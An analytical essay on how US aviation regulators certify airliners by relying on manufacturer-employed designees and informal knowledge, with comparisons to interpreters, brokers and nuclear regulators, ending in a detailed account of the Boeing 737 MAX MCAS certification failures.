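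Downer treats this as unavoidable, but the National Academies' committee thought that much of it was the agency's own doing. The FAA had once employed recognised authorities, two of whom wrote one of the earliest books on flutter, a dangerous vibration of aircraft structures. By 1980 it had unfilled senior posts, little money for training and no career path for engineers who did not want to become managers. The committee proposed a central group of first-rate specialists who would review each design at a few important stages, question its basic concepts and examine a small sample of the data. It believed that this group could satisfy itself about an aircraft without knowing every drawing in detail. The proposal kept the designees, whom the committee called "not only appropriate but indispensable".

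Downer quotes that phrase as if GAO had written it in 2004. The earlier date matters because the committee was endorsing a system in which there were about three designees per FAA employee and the agency still approved the test plans. The committee's view also suggests that Downer conflates two claims. No regulator could match the manufacturer's knowledge of every part, but this does not mean a regulator must be as far behind as the FAA was.

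### Judging the people who judge the aircraft

Even if the FAA leaves most of the technical work to designees, it can still decide who they are and whether to believe them. Downer calls this second-order regulation. The designees vouch for the aircraft because they understand it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. FAA officials therefore vouch for the designees. The officials are independent and publicly accountable, but do not understand the aircraft well enough to vouch for it themselves.

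Downer draws on historians of science, who argue that anyone who trusts a number is trusting the people who produced it. In seventeenth-century England, according to the historian Steven Shapin, people believed a gentleman's report of an experiment because of his social standing. Modern societies prefer to trust an official body, which has no stake in the result but often lacks the skill to produce one. Downer argues that such a body can use its independence to certify someone else's skill.

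Regulators in other industries described doing something similar. One who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence said a single organisation could contain groups fit for safety-critical work and others that "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". An oil industry regulator asked contractors to consult him before changing key people. In 1998 the US National Research Council advised the FAA to focus its engineering effort on the competence and integrity of design organisations rather than on finding faults in particular designs.

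Such a judgement covers more than technical skill. An aviation engineer told Downer that some people understand the technology but "cannot be trusted to do the right thing for the right reason", and that others are brilliant but unable to work with colleagues. The engineer said that where to draw the line was "a totally social question".

To judge people in this way, FAA staff need interactional expertise, which Downer believes they have. He expects that the FAA would probably notice if important engineers had serious doubts about a design, because its staff hear the industry's informal talk. *Trust and technology* (2010), his journal version of the argument, likewise describes the agency as evaluating trust instead of technology.

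The FAA has not described its work to the public this way. Its literature rarely mentions designees, and after an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, its head told a Senate inquiry that when the agency calls an airline safe, "it is safe to fly. There is no gray area." Downer thinks the agency presents its work as impersonal measurement because people would lose confidence if they knew how much it relied on manufacturers' opinions. He objects that this keeps the public from discussing whether manufacturers and regulators want the same thing, a question people are able to discuss. He also sees an advantage, since engineers can weigh unpleasant trade-offs more frankly in private.

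### How well did FAA staff know the engineers?

Downer's evidence for the FAA's skill in judging people is thin. He relies mostly on official reports, along with remarks anonymous engineers sent him between 2005 and 2009 and the two British interviews from the 1990s. The engineers explain why the FAA has to trust designees. But he presents no certification official explaining how they came to trust one designee and doubt another, and no case in which the FAA rejected a design because it distrusted the people behind it. He infers the staff's interactional expertise from the fact that they work closely with the engineers and depend on them.

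The official reports give reasons to doubt the inference. In 1987, 58 per cent of the engineers in the Seattle branch that certified electrical, mechanical and software systems had at least six years' experience of FAA certification work. Mead testified that the figure had fallen to about 17 per cent by April 1993. More than half of the engineers with primary responsibility for certifying the Boeing 777 had never worked on a major certification project before. Boeing officials told GAO that the company had to educate a new set of FAA staff for each project. Only one of the 12 FAA engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles had attended a software course in the previous three fiscal years. Collins needed years among physicists to learn whose opinion to discount, and he lost the ability when he stopped seeing them regularly. Many of these officials had not been in their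 jobs long enough to acquire that ability.

Downer also supports his account with a GAO review of the records of 90 certification engineers. GAO found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported their work, while many had taken courses in management and human relations. Downer takes this as a sign that the agency puts judging people first. GAO considered poor training one reason the FAA supervised its designees inconsistently. The records do not show which reading is right, because an agency that had neglected to train its engineers would have produced the same ones.

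A regulator that relies on judging people should supervise them well. GAO found in 2004 that FAA offices used inconsistent criteria to select and dismiss designees, and that the agency's databases lacked complete information on designees' performance. Over seven years the FAA had evaluated only six of its 18 designee programmes, though its aircraft certification service had evaluated five of its own six. GAO did not find that the weak oversight had caused systematic safety problems. Still, when officials don't record their judgements of a designee, their successors have to start from scratch, which is a serious weakness when so many of the staff are new.

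Mead's testimony also contains a case that supports Downer. One of the FAA's few in-house specialists heard from someone in the industry that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices on the skin of the fuselage that keep cracks from growing to a dangerous size. He intervened, and said that Boeing was reviewing its testing procedures as a result. The engineer handling the certification had not consulted him because she believed there was no problem. A personal contact had alerted him to an issue that the formal procedure missed, but he already had the expertise to see at once why it mattered. The FAA had identified a need for 23 such specialists but employed eight.

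The National Academies' committee noticed a more modest benefit of having officials ask questions. Company engineers had to brief FAA staff systematically on the design, and while preparing to explain it they could check that they had overlooked nothing important. The committee considered this by no means trivial, but not sufficient. Officials in this role need much less expertise than in Downer's account, because they have to follow the explanation and ask sensible questions but don't need to know which engineers to believe.

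### Do manufacturers want what the public wants?

If FAA staff often could not judge the designees well, something else must have kept designees from approving dangerous aircraft. The usual explanation is that manufacturers want safe aircraft too. The National Academies' committee relied partly on this when it rejected the charge that designees had a conflict of interest. It listed four safeguards:

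- engineers want to keep a reputation for integrity
- manufacturers need a safe and reliable product, and designees mostly do reviews that the company would want done anyway
- FAA staff supervise the designees
- the FAA keeps the most critical decisions for itself

By 1993 GAO had cast doubt on the last two, which left the engineers' consciences and the company's interest in its own product.

The aviation industry and its engineers both have reasons to want safe aircraft. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Downer quotes, observed that aviation profits depend on safety, and that crash victims are highly visible and can include members of Congress and of the industry. Shipping companies, by contrast, have insurance that shields them from much of the cost of a disaster. Aviation engineers also know that they and their families will fly in the aircraft they approve.

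The DC-10 shows how severe the penalty can be. After a series of widely reported accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the airline TWA took out full-page advertisements to say it owned no DC-10s, and American Airlines promoted routes it served only with Boeings. Airlines around the world cancelled options to buy the plane, and few bought its successor, the MD-11. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing.

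However, Downer calls the DC-10's bad reputation statistically questionable. If he is right, passengers and airlines punished the company for how dangerous its aircraft seemed, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it was. The punishment also came after the crashes. A manufacturer deciding whether to pay for another test must weigh a large, certain delay now against a small chance of ruin years later. Downer points out that companies often stake their survival on a new design's commercial success.

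Competition can turn manufacturers against a safety rule even when they want to build safe aircraft. In 1980 Boeing and Douglas were both resisting a stricter rule on how much runway an aircraft needs to accelerate and then stop safely. FAA staff told the committee that Boeing feared the rule would put its 757 at a disadvantage against the Douglas DC-9-80, and that Douglas feared the same for the DC-9-80 against Boeing's 737. A regulator can remove that reason for resistance by applying the same rule to both companies at the same time, but two FAA regional offices were treating them differently.

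Interests diverge further over how to help people survive a crash. Downer cites some estimates that fire, smoke or toxic fumes caused about three-quarters of deaths in crashes where the impact was survivable. Campaigners have asked for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats, but airlines resist such changes because they cost money and may put passengers off. Downer adds that the FAA finds it hard to argue for them because it defines a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. The National Academies' committee had also found that manufacturers gave survivability less priority than airworthiness and reliability, and it had urged the FAA to take the lead on survivability.

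Downer accepts most of the objections to the shared-interest argument but considers criticism of the designee system largely moot, because the FAA would depend on manufacturers' knowledge however it organised its relationship with them. This is a good reason to keep designees, but it doesn't show that their judgments are right or settle how many of its own specialists the FAA should employ to question them.

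### Stable designs and long service

In his 2017 paper, Downer gives a different explanation of why airliners are so safe. For the reasons given above, the calculations behind a type certificate cannot establish reliability to one failure in a billion hours. Yet airliners fly enough for their actual record to be compared with the prediction, and they are about as reliable as the calculations claim. He cites an estimate that a person who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

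He argues that the FAA infers a new airliner's reliability from the service record of earlier aircraft, and doesn't really predict it from tests. Because most of the design is carried over, the agency satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as its predecessors. An army rates its rifles in much the same way, by counting how often they have failed in use.

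This only works if designs change slowly, and manufacturers do delay innovations that would save them money. Electronic flight controls and composite materials make aircraft lighter, which cuts fuel costs, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. The industry also investigates its failures thoroughly. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress had cracked the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons are specific, so they are useful only while new aircraft resemble earlier ones.

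Downer gives Concorde as an example of an aircraft that broke with the pattern. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required new wings, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. Downer calculates that this makes Concorde at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and concludes that the regulators were wrong about it. But a single crash cannot support so firm a conclusion, because by the usual statistical methods this record is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 flights and one in two million. Concorde shows how little anyone can learn about the reliability of an aircraft that flies so rarely.

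The later explanation weakens the earlier one without replacing it. Somebody still has to decide whether a change to an aircraft is as minor as the manufacturer claims, and an official who knows the engineers may decide better than one who does not. But if most of the reliability comes from decades of service, aviation's safety record is poor evidence that the FAA is good at judging people. Mead, of GAO, attributed the safety of American designs largely to the manufacturers' efforts and expertise, and said it was unclear how much FAA staff added.

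Which explanation is right matters in practice when a technology is new. If safety came mainly from trusting the right engineers, a regulator could repeat the FAA's success wherever it found honest and competent ones. But if it came mainly from service experience, even the most honest engineers would have to guess about failures no one had seen yet. Downer argues that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied in design ever to build up a service record like that of airliners, so their regulators really do have to rely on tests and models.

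## What do brokers, translators and informal contacts tell a regulator?

An official who judges engineers instead of their designs needs to find out what the engineers think. The official might rely on a translator, on someone who works in both regulation and engineering, or on unrecorded conversations. Each can leave out or distort something the official needs to know.

### Trading without full understanding

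People can work together without agreeing on what they are doing. The historian of physics Peter Galison called this a trading zone, after anthropologists' studies of how peoples with different languages and customs exchange goods. When physicists and engineers developed radar, both used the term "equivalent circuit", but the physicists connected it to field theory while the engineers treated it as an extension of their radio toolkit. A limited shared language let them do the work without settling the difference. Galison (2010) refines the idea in *Trading with the Enemy* by testing it against objections.

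Much of the communication between a regulator and a manufacturer fits this description. An engine designer and an FAA official can agree on a bird test at 200 knots, although the designer is thinking about stress in a blade and the official about a condition for a certificate. The agreed figure reaches the decision, but the designer's doubts about it may not, because the official's form has no place to record them.

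In one case from magnetic resonance imaging, such an exchange went wrong even though nobody mistranslated a word. Surgeons saw a lesion in a scan where an engineer who knew the machine would have recognised an artefact caused by how the surgeons were using it. It took someone with expertise in both physics and surgery to see how each side read the image and work out procedures that corrected the problem.

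### Interpreters in the steelworks

Interpreters face the same difficulty, and it is easier to observe in their case. In *The role of interactional expertise in interpreting*, Ribeiro (2007) studied three Japanese–Portuguese interpreters who had spent more than thirty years helping a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one. They did not make steel, but their work had immersed them in the language of people who did. Ribeiro considers them interactional experts and says they could not have done the job without that expertise.

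Interpreters at another stage of such a transfer had no time to become fluent. From the late 1950s, Japanese companies helped to build and start up Usiminas, a steelworks in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Hasegawa's study of its interpreters, *ウジミナス建設・操業開始期における通訳者* (長谷川, 2015), draws on company histories, memoirs and interviews with eight former employees. More than 500 people came from Japan between 1958 and 1966, but Hasegawa could identify only six professional interpreters. A Japanese manager recalled that single words, gestures and drawings were enough for simple everyday matters, but that nobody understood anything once technical terms came in.

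Usiminas made do with bilingual clerks, labourers and engineers as interpreters, and often sent them into an unfamiliar part of the works without time to prepare. Some of the words they met were in no dictionary. Japanese steelworkers used terms borrowed from English or German without knowing the original spelling, as well as terms current at only one plant in Japan, and some had made up their own.

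The engineers were the best interpreters because they understood the subject, but Usiminas was short of engineers too. One was so busy with other work that the company ordered a young technician to take over his daily meeting of about 20 people. The technician refused at first, and remembered wanting to run away. A regulator has the same problem when it uses its few good engineers to explain things to everybody else.

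The interpreters also altered what they heard. One engineer replaced hurtful words with milder ones and sometimes treated a belligerent remark as a question. This helped people keep working together, which was what Usiminas needed. But if an official had been trying to find out how worried an engineer was, the softened version would have left out the most useful part of the message.

Translating word for word did not solve the problem either. In 1965 an engineer named Suzuki wrote in the works newsletter that interpreters should become machines. He admitted that an interpreter who works this way passes on the speaker's mistakes, even after noticing them, and that listeners tend to blame the interpreter. An interpreter who does not know steelmaking may repeat nonsense without realising it, and one who does may notice the mistake but keep quiet because correcting a superior is risky.

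These memories were recorded some forty years later, and eight people are too few to show how often such things happened. Still, they suggest that a regulator should ask who prepared the summary it is reading, whether that person could have spotted an error, and whether they would have dared to mention it. *Interactional expertise as a determiner of specialized translator's competence (2017)* proposes that translators acquire the knowledge they need through practice-oriented work with specialists. That would help interpreters notice errors, but it wouldn't make them less afraid to point them out.

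### Brokers in the earthquake laboratory

A broker belongs partly to two communities and carries information and judgements between them. Downer takes the term from a study of an earthquake-engineering laboratory and applies it to the FAA. He says the agency's staff move between the public, policymakers and engineers, and constantly negotiate with manufacturers about design choices.

*Concrete practices* (Sims 1999) examines how a laboratory test on a specimen can show what a building will do in an earthquake. Every regulator who relies on tests faces this kind of problem. Some scholars attribute the connection to specialists' collective agreement that the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. Sims argues that in many cases the connection is more practical. Skilled people, material objects and representations such as drawings circulate between the laboratory, construction, universities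 and design offices, forming what Sims calls a "chain of practices" through which testing changes how people build.

This suggests why both builders and designers might believe a broker. A builder is more likely to accept a result from someone who knows how a crew pours concrete, and a designer is more likely to accept it from someone who can put it in a form that fits the calculations. Each can check the broker's competence in the work they know. They have to trust the broker on the rest, but they have seen the broker get something right.

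Test results can reach building rules through such a chain. Precast concrete, made in pieces at a factory, is cheaper and faster to put up than concrete poured on site. But it had a poor record in earthquakes, and building codes had traditionally discouraged it in earthquake-prone areas. Universities, industry and the US National Science Foundation worked together for ten years on ways to make it safe. MIT Technology Review reported that Nigel Priestley, the structural engineer who coordinated the work, expected the results to form the basis of new design recommendations.

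The chain can also pass on errors. If a laboratory crew makes a joint more carefully than a building crew would, the joint will do better in the test than in a real building. Someone who knows both the laboratory and the building site might notice the difference, but an official who sees only the test results would not. Builders who hope to use the cheaper method also have a reason not to look hard for such differences.

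### Patients who learned trial science

The AIDS activists of the late 1980s became brokers from a much weaker position. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes how in *Impure Science* (1996). Many people with AIDS wanted access to experimental drugs because they had little else to hope for. Researchers wanted clean data, so they often excluded patients who were taking other medicines. Some trials also gave a placebo to people who might die before the study ended.

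Most activists in groups such as ACT UP had no scientific training. They read clinical trial protocols, attended conferences and took lessons from sympathetic scientists, and within a few years they could argue with researchers about how to design a trial.

The activists also knew how patients were breaking trial rules, which the researchers needed to hear. Some patients had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo. Some shared pills with others in the trial, and some secretly took forbidden medicines. A design that looked rigorous on paper could produce poor data because patients would not follow it. The activists argued that trials that patients could accept would be better science as well as kinder.

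Researchers found AIDS activists credible partly because the activists had learned their language, and partly because they could influence whether patients enrolled in trials. Patients accepted the activists as representatives because many of them had the disease or had friends who did. Epstein adds that the activists joined an existing argument among biostatisticians about whether trials should study uniform groups under strict conditions or resemble ordinary medical practice. Some respected scientists therefore already agreed with them. By the early 1990s, activists had seats on the committees of the federal AIDS trials network, and researchers had relaxed some of the restrictions on who could take part.

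But as some activists mastered the science, they grew apart from others in the movement who had not, and the two groups disagreed about how closely to work with researchers. Some who had pushed for faster drug approval also came to worry that it left doctors without good evidence of which drugs prolonged life. A broker who spends years learning to talk to one group may gradually stop representing the other.

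The activists had first-hand knowledge of the patients' lives, and the researchers could not run trials without patients, so the activists' success doesn't show that fluency alone is enough. An official who has only learned the vocabulary has less to offer but can withhold approval, which gives engineers a reason to keep talking.

### What engineers say about one another

Some of what a regulator most needs to know is never written down, such as which team is weak, which test the company rushed and which design makes people uneasy. According to Downer, the FAA hears this kind of talk through its designees. One engineer told him that peers were the best judges of "those who can and those who can't, but talk a good game". Downer admits that gossip is neither exact nor verifiable, but he thinks regulators rely heavily on it.

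An official can learn more from informal contacts by working on site. Since the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the early 2020s it had at least two at each operating site. They walked around the plant, sat in on planning meetings, watched tests and repairs, and read the reports workers filed about problems they found. NRC rules required the company to give them an office and the same immediate access as its own employees. Company staff were not allowed to warn one another that an inspector was on the way. Workers could take a concern to an inspector in private.

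To keep inspectors from growing too close to a plant, the NRC generally limited postings to seven years. But the limit also removes people who have spent years learning whom to trust. Having two inspectors leave at different times can reduce this loss, since the one who stays can introduce the newcomer.

Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had resident inspectors at the site during the years the hole formed.

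### Negotiating access in France

French nuclear regulation has relied on continuous discussion between experts and operators, a style that English-speaking specialists have called "French cooking". For *Prescrire la sureté, négocier l'expertise* (2010), Rolina spent more than three years with about a dozen human-factors specialists, who assess how an installation organises and trains its staff. They worked for an institute that advised the nuclear safety authority and has since merged with it. Rolina followed three assessments closely and attended more than forty meetings.

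The operators bargained over what the specialists could see. During a safety review of an experimental reactor, the operator stopped the specialists from interviewing the people who ran it. When they assessed how the electricity company EDF managed its staff's skills, they expected access to one or two sites, and EDF offered three. EDF kept its wider personnel policy out of the study but, after a dispute, let them see documents on recruitment and internal transfers. Ten people then carried out nearly 120 interviews and 50 observations over 11 weeks. They found weaknesses in how EDF managed the skills of one group of supervisory staff, and an EDF representative admitted that the company had thought it was doing better.

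Operators also bargained over the wording of recommendations and the time they had to carry them out. Rolina traces this to gaps in the available knowledge. The specialists mostly compared an installation with an unwritten checklist of good organisation, such as clear responsibilities and adequate training. They could rarely show how much an improvement would reduce the risk of an accident. That would have meant working out how a particular weakness might lead to an accident, which took technical help and long visits. One specialist, whose manager had asked for such a demonstration, complained that there was no time.

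An operator that can decide whom an expert interviews has some influence over what the expert concludes. Rolina thinks this is poorly described as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of those it regulates. Despite the resemblance, experts and operators opposed each other vigorously, and the experts could make threats. When one operator submitted an incomplete safety file, a department head at the institute wrote that, without better evidence, the limits on fissile material would usually be much lower, which could severely restrict operations. The operator then produced a more thorough analysis.

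That is good evidence that these experts were not serving the industry, but weaker evidence that the bargaining did no harm, since nobody can know what the reactor staff would have told them otherwise.

### Asking companies to report themselves

The FAA has tried to get information by making it safer to confess. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, used interviews and observation to study three of its programmes:

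- Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information.
- Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline's employees report problems to a committee that includes the airline, the FAA and usually a union.
- Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation can escape a fine if it stops the violation at once and corrects the cause.

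National rules created some trust, but Mills and Reiss found that local officials and airlines had to build the rest through personal relationships. Trust varied by region as a result, and often depended on how strictly the local office enforced the rules. The number of disclosures is hard to interpret because an airline that reports few problems may have few, or may not trust its inspectors enough to mention them.

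Trust can also lead regulators to ignore warning signs. Mills and Reiss give the example of Southwest Airlines, which told the FAA in March 2007 that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. To qualify for the disclosure programme, Southwest had to stop the violation, which meant grounding the aircraft until it had inspected them. Instead, with the knowledge of a supervisor at the local FAA office, it flew them on more than 1,400 further flights over about a week, and six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks.

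Inspectors in the same office had worried about the airline's maintenance for years. Two of them testified to Congress in 2008, and the Transportation Department's inspector general told the same hearing that the office had become too close to Southwest. The FAA had information from both the airline, which had confessed, and the FAA's own inspectors, who had complained, but the supervisor who trusted Southwest also controlled what happened to the complaints.

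### Turning a rumour into a question

Informal knowledge is more useful when the people involved expect to meet again. Rolina found that experts in France used one assessment to check what an operator had done about the recommendations from the previous one. An operator could win an argument about a deadline, but it would later have to show what it had done with the time. An official who meets a company only once has no such record to compare with its promises.

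Friendly contact also won't help a regulator much if people can't safely raise problems. NASA removes names from safety reports to protect pilots who could otherwise lose their licence for being honest. The interpreters at Usiminas who noticed a superior's mistake had no such protection, and neither do engineers whose managers sit in on every meeting with the regulator.

Even a person who speaks freely may be mistaken, resentful or loyal to a friend, so an official needs more than one source. Suppose one engineer in five would complain about a sound design, and three in five about a flawed one. One complaint makes the odds of a flaw three times as high as before. A complaint from a second engineer who reached the same view independently makes them nine times as high as they were at the start, but one from an engineer who is only repeating the first adds nothing. To tell the difference, the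 official has to know which sources talk to each other.

A rumour is rarely enough to justify refusing a certificate, but an official who knows the technology well enough can use it to decide which record to request or which test to repeat. The FAA specialist who heard that Boeing had left crack stoppers out of the 777 could act on the remark because he understood fuselages.

The French specialists had a procedure for raising concerns they could not yet prove. While assessing EDF, they became concerned about cancelled training courses, but did not yet know how many EDF was cancelling or why. They made a recommendation, and EDF objected that it would be expensive and asked what objective grounds they had. They replied that they wanted to be able to see what was happening. A standing group of experts heard both sides and kept the recommendation with minor wording changes. A few months later,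 the safety authority made it a formal demand to EDF.

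## Does the Boeing 737 MAX show that the arrangement fails?

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Several Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew about weaknesses in the software, but investigators found no sign that they had told the agency before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

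Downer had expected such doubts to reach the FAA through informal talk, but he was describing designees whom FAA engineers had vetted and regularly dealt with. The FAA had changed that arrangement by the time Boeing designed the MAX.

### Letting the manufacturer choose the designees

A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise whole organisations, instead of individual engineers, to make certification findings. Approved manufacturers could then select and manage the employees who did this work. The system, called Organization Designation Authorization, took four years to introduce fully. The FAA intended to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and have its own engineers review anything new or critical to safety.

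Dostert, in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, compares the two systems from the viewpoint of an FAA safety engineer. In the old system, the same FAA engineers vetted each designee and decided how much authority to grant, based on what they had seen of the designee's work. Designees could call those engineers directly. In the new system, Boeing chose the designees and judged their competence itself, and the designees needed permission to contact the FAA.

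The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes a slightly looser rule. Designees had to try to solve problems inside Boeing's unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to call the FAA directly only to clarify a method of compliance that the agency had already documented, so unease about a design was not enough reason to call. Designees also had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

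The FAA also discouraged contact. Dostert reports that FAA managers told General Electric not to have designees call, because the local office had nobody free to answer.

Under the new rule, FAA staff mostly judged the organisation that chose the designees instead of the designees. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by Democratic staff, calls this "systems oversight". An official can audit a company's procedure for selecting designees without learning which of them is worried about a design.

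### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, putting larger engines on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines' size and position made the nose tend to rise too readily at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

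Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the two managers in charge of the programme approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, where it had to move the stabiliser further to have the same effect. According to Dostert, the redesign gave MCAS four times as much authority. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time and could activate again after a pilot had corrected it.

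In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic majority's staff used Boeing's internal records to reconstruct what its employees knew:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. At least four designees knew about the test.
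- In June 2013 employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser. They feared that calling it a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot on a test flight, a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting the software might end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.
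- In August 2017, after certification, Boeing reported to its supplier that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs. A designee accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020.

The House committee found no evidence that designees had told the FAA about the simulator test, the reason for the 2013 wording, the 2016 doubts or the broken warning. In several of these cases, no rule required them to.

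### What the FAA was told

The FAA received documents about MCAS, but its engineers could hardly have understood the system from them. Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing submitted many of its documents as revisions of those for the previous model, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. According to the technical review, Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speed. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, shortly before it authorised its own flight tests, which was too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the analysis appeared only in Boeing's internal papers.

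Hours after the two managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who granted the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the extension of MCAS to low speed, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training had not.

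The FAA was also giving up the work that might have let its engineers find out. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing. According to Dostert, the manager of the relevant FAA section told the inspector general that the reasons were limited resources and a tight schedule.

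### Assumptions that needed a specialist

An FAA specialist who had examined the safety case might have questioned how quickly Boeing expected pilots to react. To show that pilots could cope with a misplaced stabiliser, Boeing relied on a test with the stabiliser 0.6 degrees out of position. The normal electric control, at 0.2 degrees a second, would take three seconds to move it that far. MCAS, at 0.27 degrees a second, would move it about 0.8 degrees in that time. In ten seconds, less time than the test pilot had needed to react, MCAS would move it more than four times as far as in the test.

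The three-second figure came from FAA rules, so the regulator shared responsibility for the weakness. The technical review team could not determine the basis for the agency's guidance on reaction times. The team traced the figure to a period when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected.

A specialist might also have questioned how Boeing calculated the risk of a malfunction. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10,000,000. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the fault by 1 in 1,000, because the aircraft would seldom be in certain flight conditions. The fault itself could then have a probability as high as 1 in 10,000.

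The technical review team said this was not a standard approach, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was for choosing which conditions to test in flight. The accidents suggest that the difference matters because the danger did not depend on a rare manoeuvre. Both aircraft had recently taken off when the false readings set off MCAS.

### The two flights

The Indonesian aircraft had almost crashed the day before. A mechanic fitted a replacement sensor, and on the next flight its false readings activated MCAS. A third pilot, travelling in a spare seat on the flight deck, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off this power.

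The next crew therefore did not know what had worked. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then ordered airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but allowed the MAX to keep flying. In Ethiopia the following March, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes before another MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

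A review by the FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. Designees or other Boeing engineers had raised both before certification.

### Too few experts, or experts left out?

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, while Boeing's designated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA could assign only two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes, and some of them were new engineers with little certification experience. It also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In February 2021, nearly two years after the second crash, the inspector general still found only 25 engineers and technical project managers in the office.

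The technical review team attributed part of the problem to FAA engineers' lack of involvement. It thought this might have left them unable to assess compliance, and that their involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This suggests that the agency had people who could have recognised the problem if they had seen it. Most aircraft engineers would readily agree that a powerful system should not depend on one sensor, but the assumptions about pilots' reactions were harder to judge without a specialist.

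The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that taking over the designees' work would require 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion. Dostert answers that the agency had certified several earlier Boeing airliners with fewer staff than its Seattle certification office had when he was writing. Those earlier certifications also relied on designees, so they do not show that the FAA could have done all the work itself, but it did not need 10,000 engineers to review one new flight-control system.

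The evidence better supports fragmented information as a cause, because it misled people inside Boeing too. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the 2016 redesign. He told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. A larger FAA team reading the same scattered documents might have missed the same things.

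### Pressure on designees and on FAA specialists

Manufacturers generally want safe aircraft, but Boeing had a large and immediate financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS and the safety question it raised. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator for the MAX. The discounts could have totaled nearly $400 million.

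In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of responding designees said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had already seen signs of divided loyalty, and in a 2015 settlement it stipulated that the two most senior people in Boeing's designee organisation "will not advocate" for the company. The technical review team also found signs of undue pressure, and noted that FAA interviews with designees had led to a formal finding about it.

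The survey is good evidence that many designees felt pressure, but it cannot show that fear kept the ones who knew about MCAS from calling the FAA. Some of them spoke up inside Boeing. They may have stayed silent towards the agency as much because of the procedures as because of fear, since they were supposed to settle matters within the company and often did not have to report doubts to anyone else.

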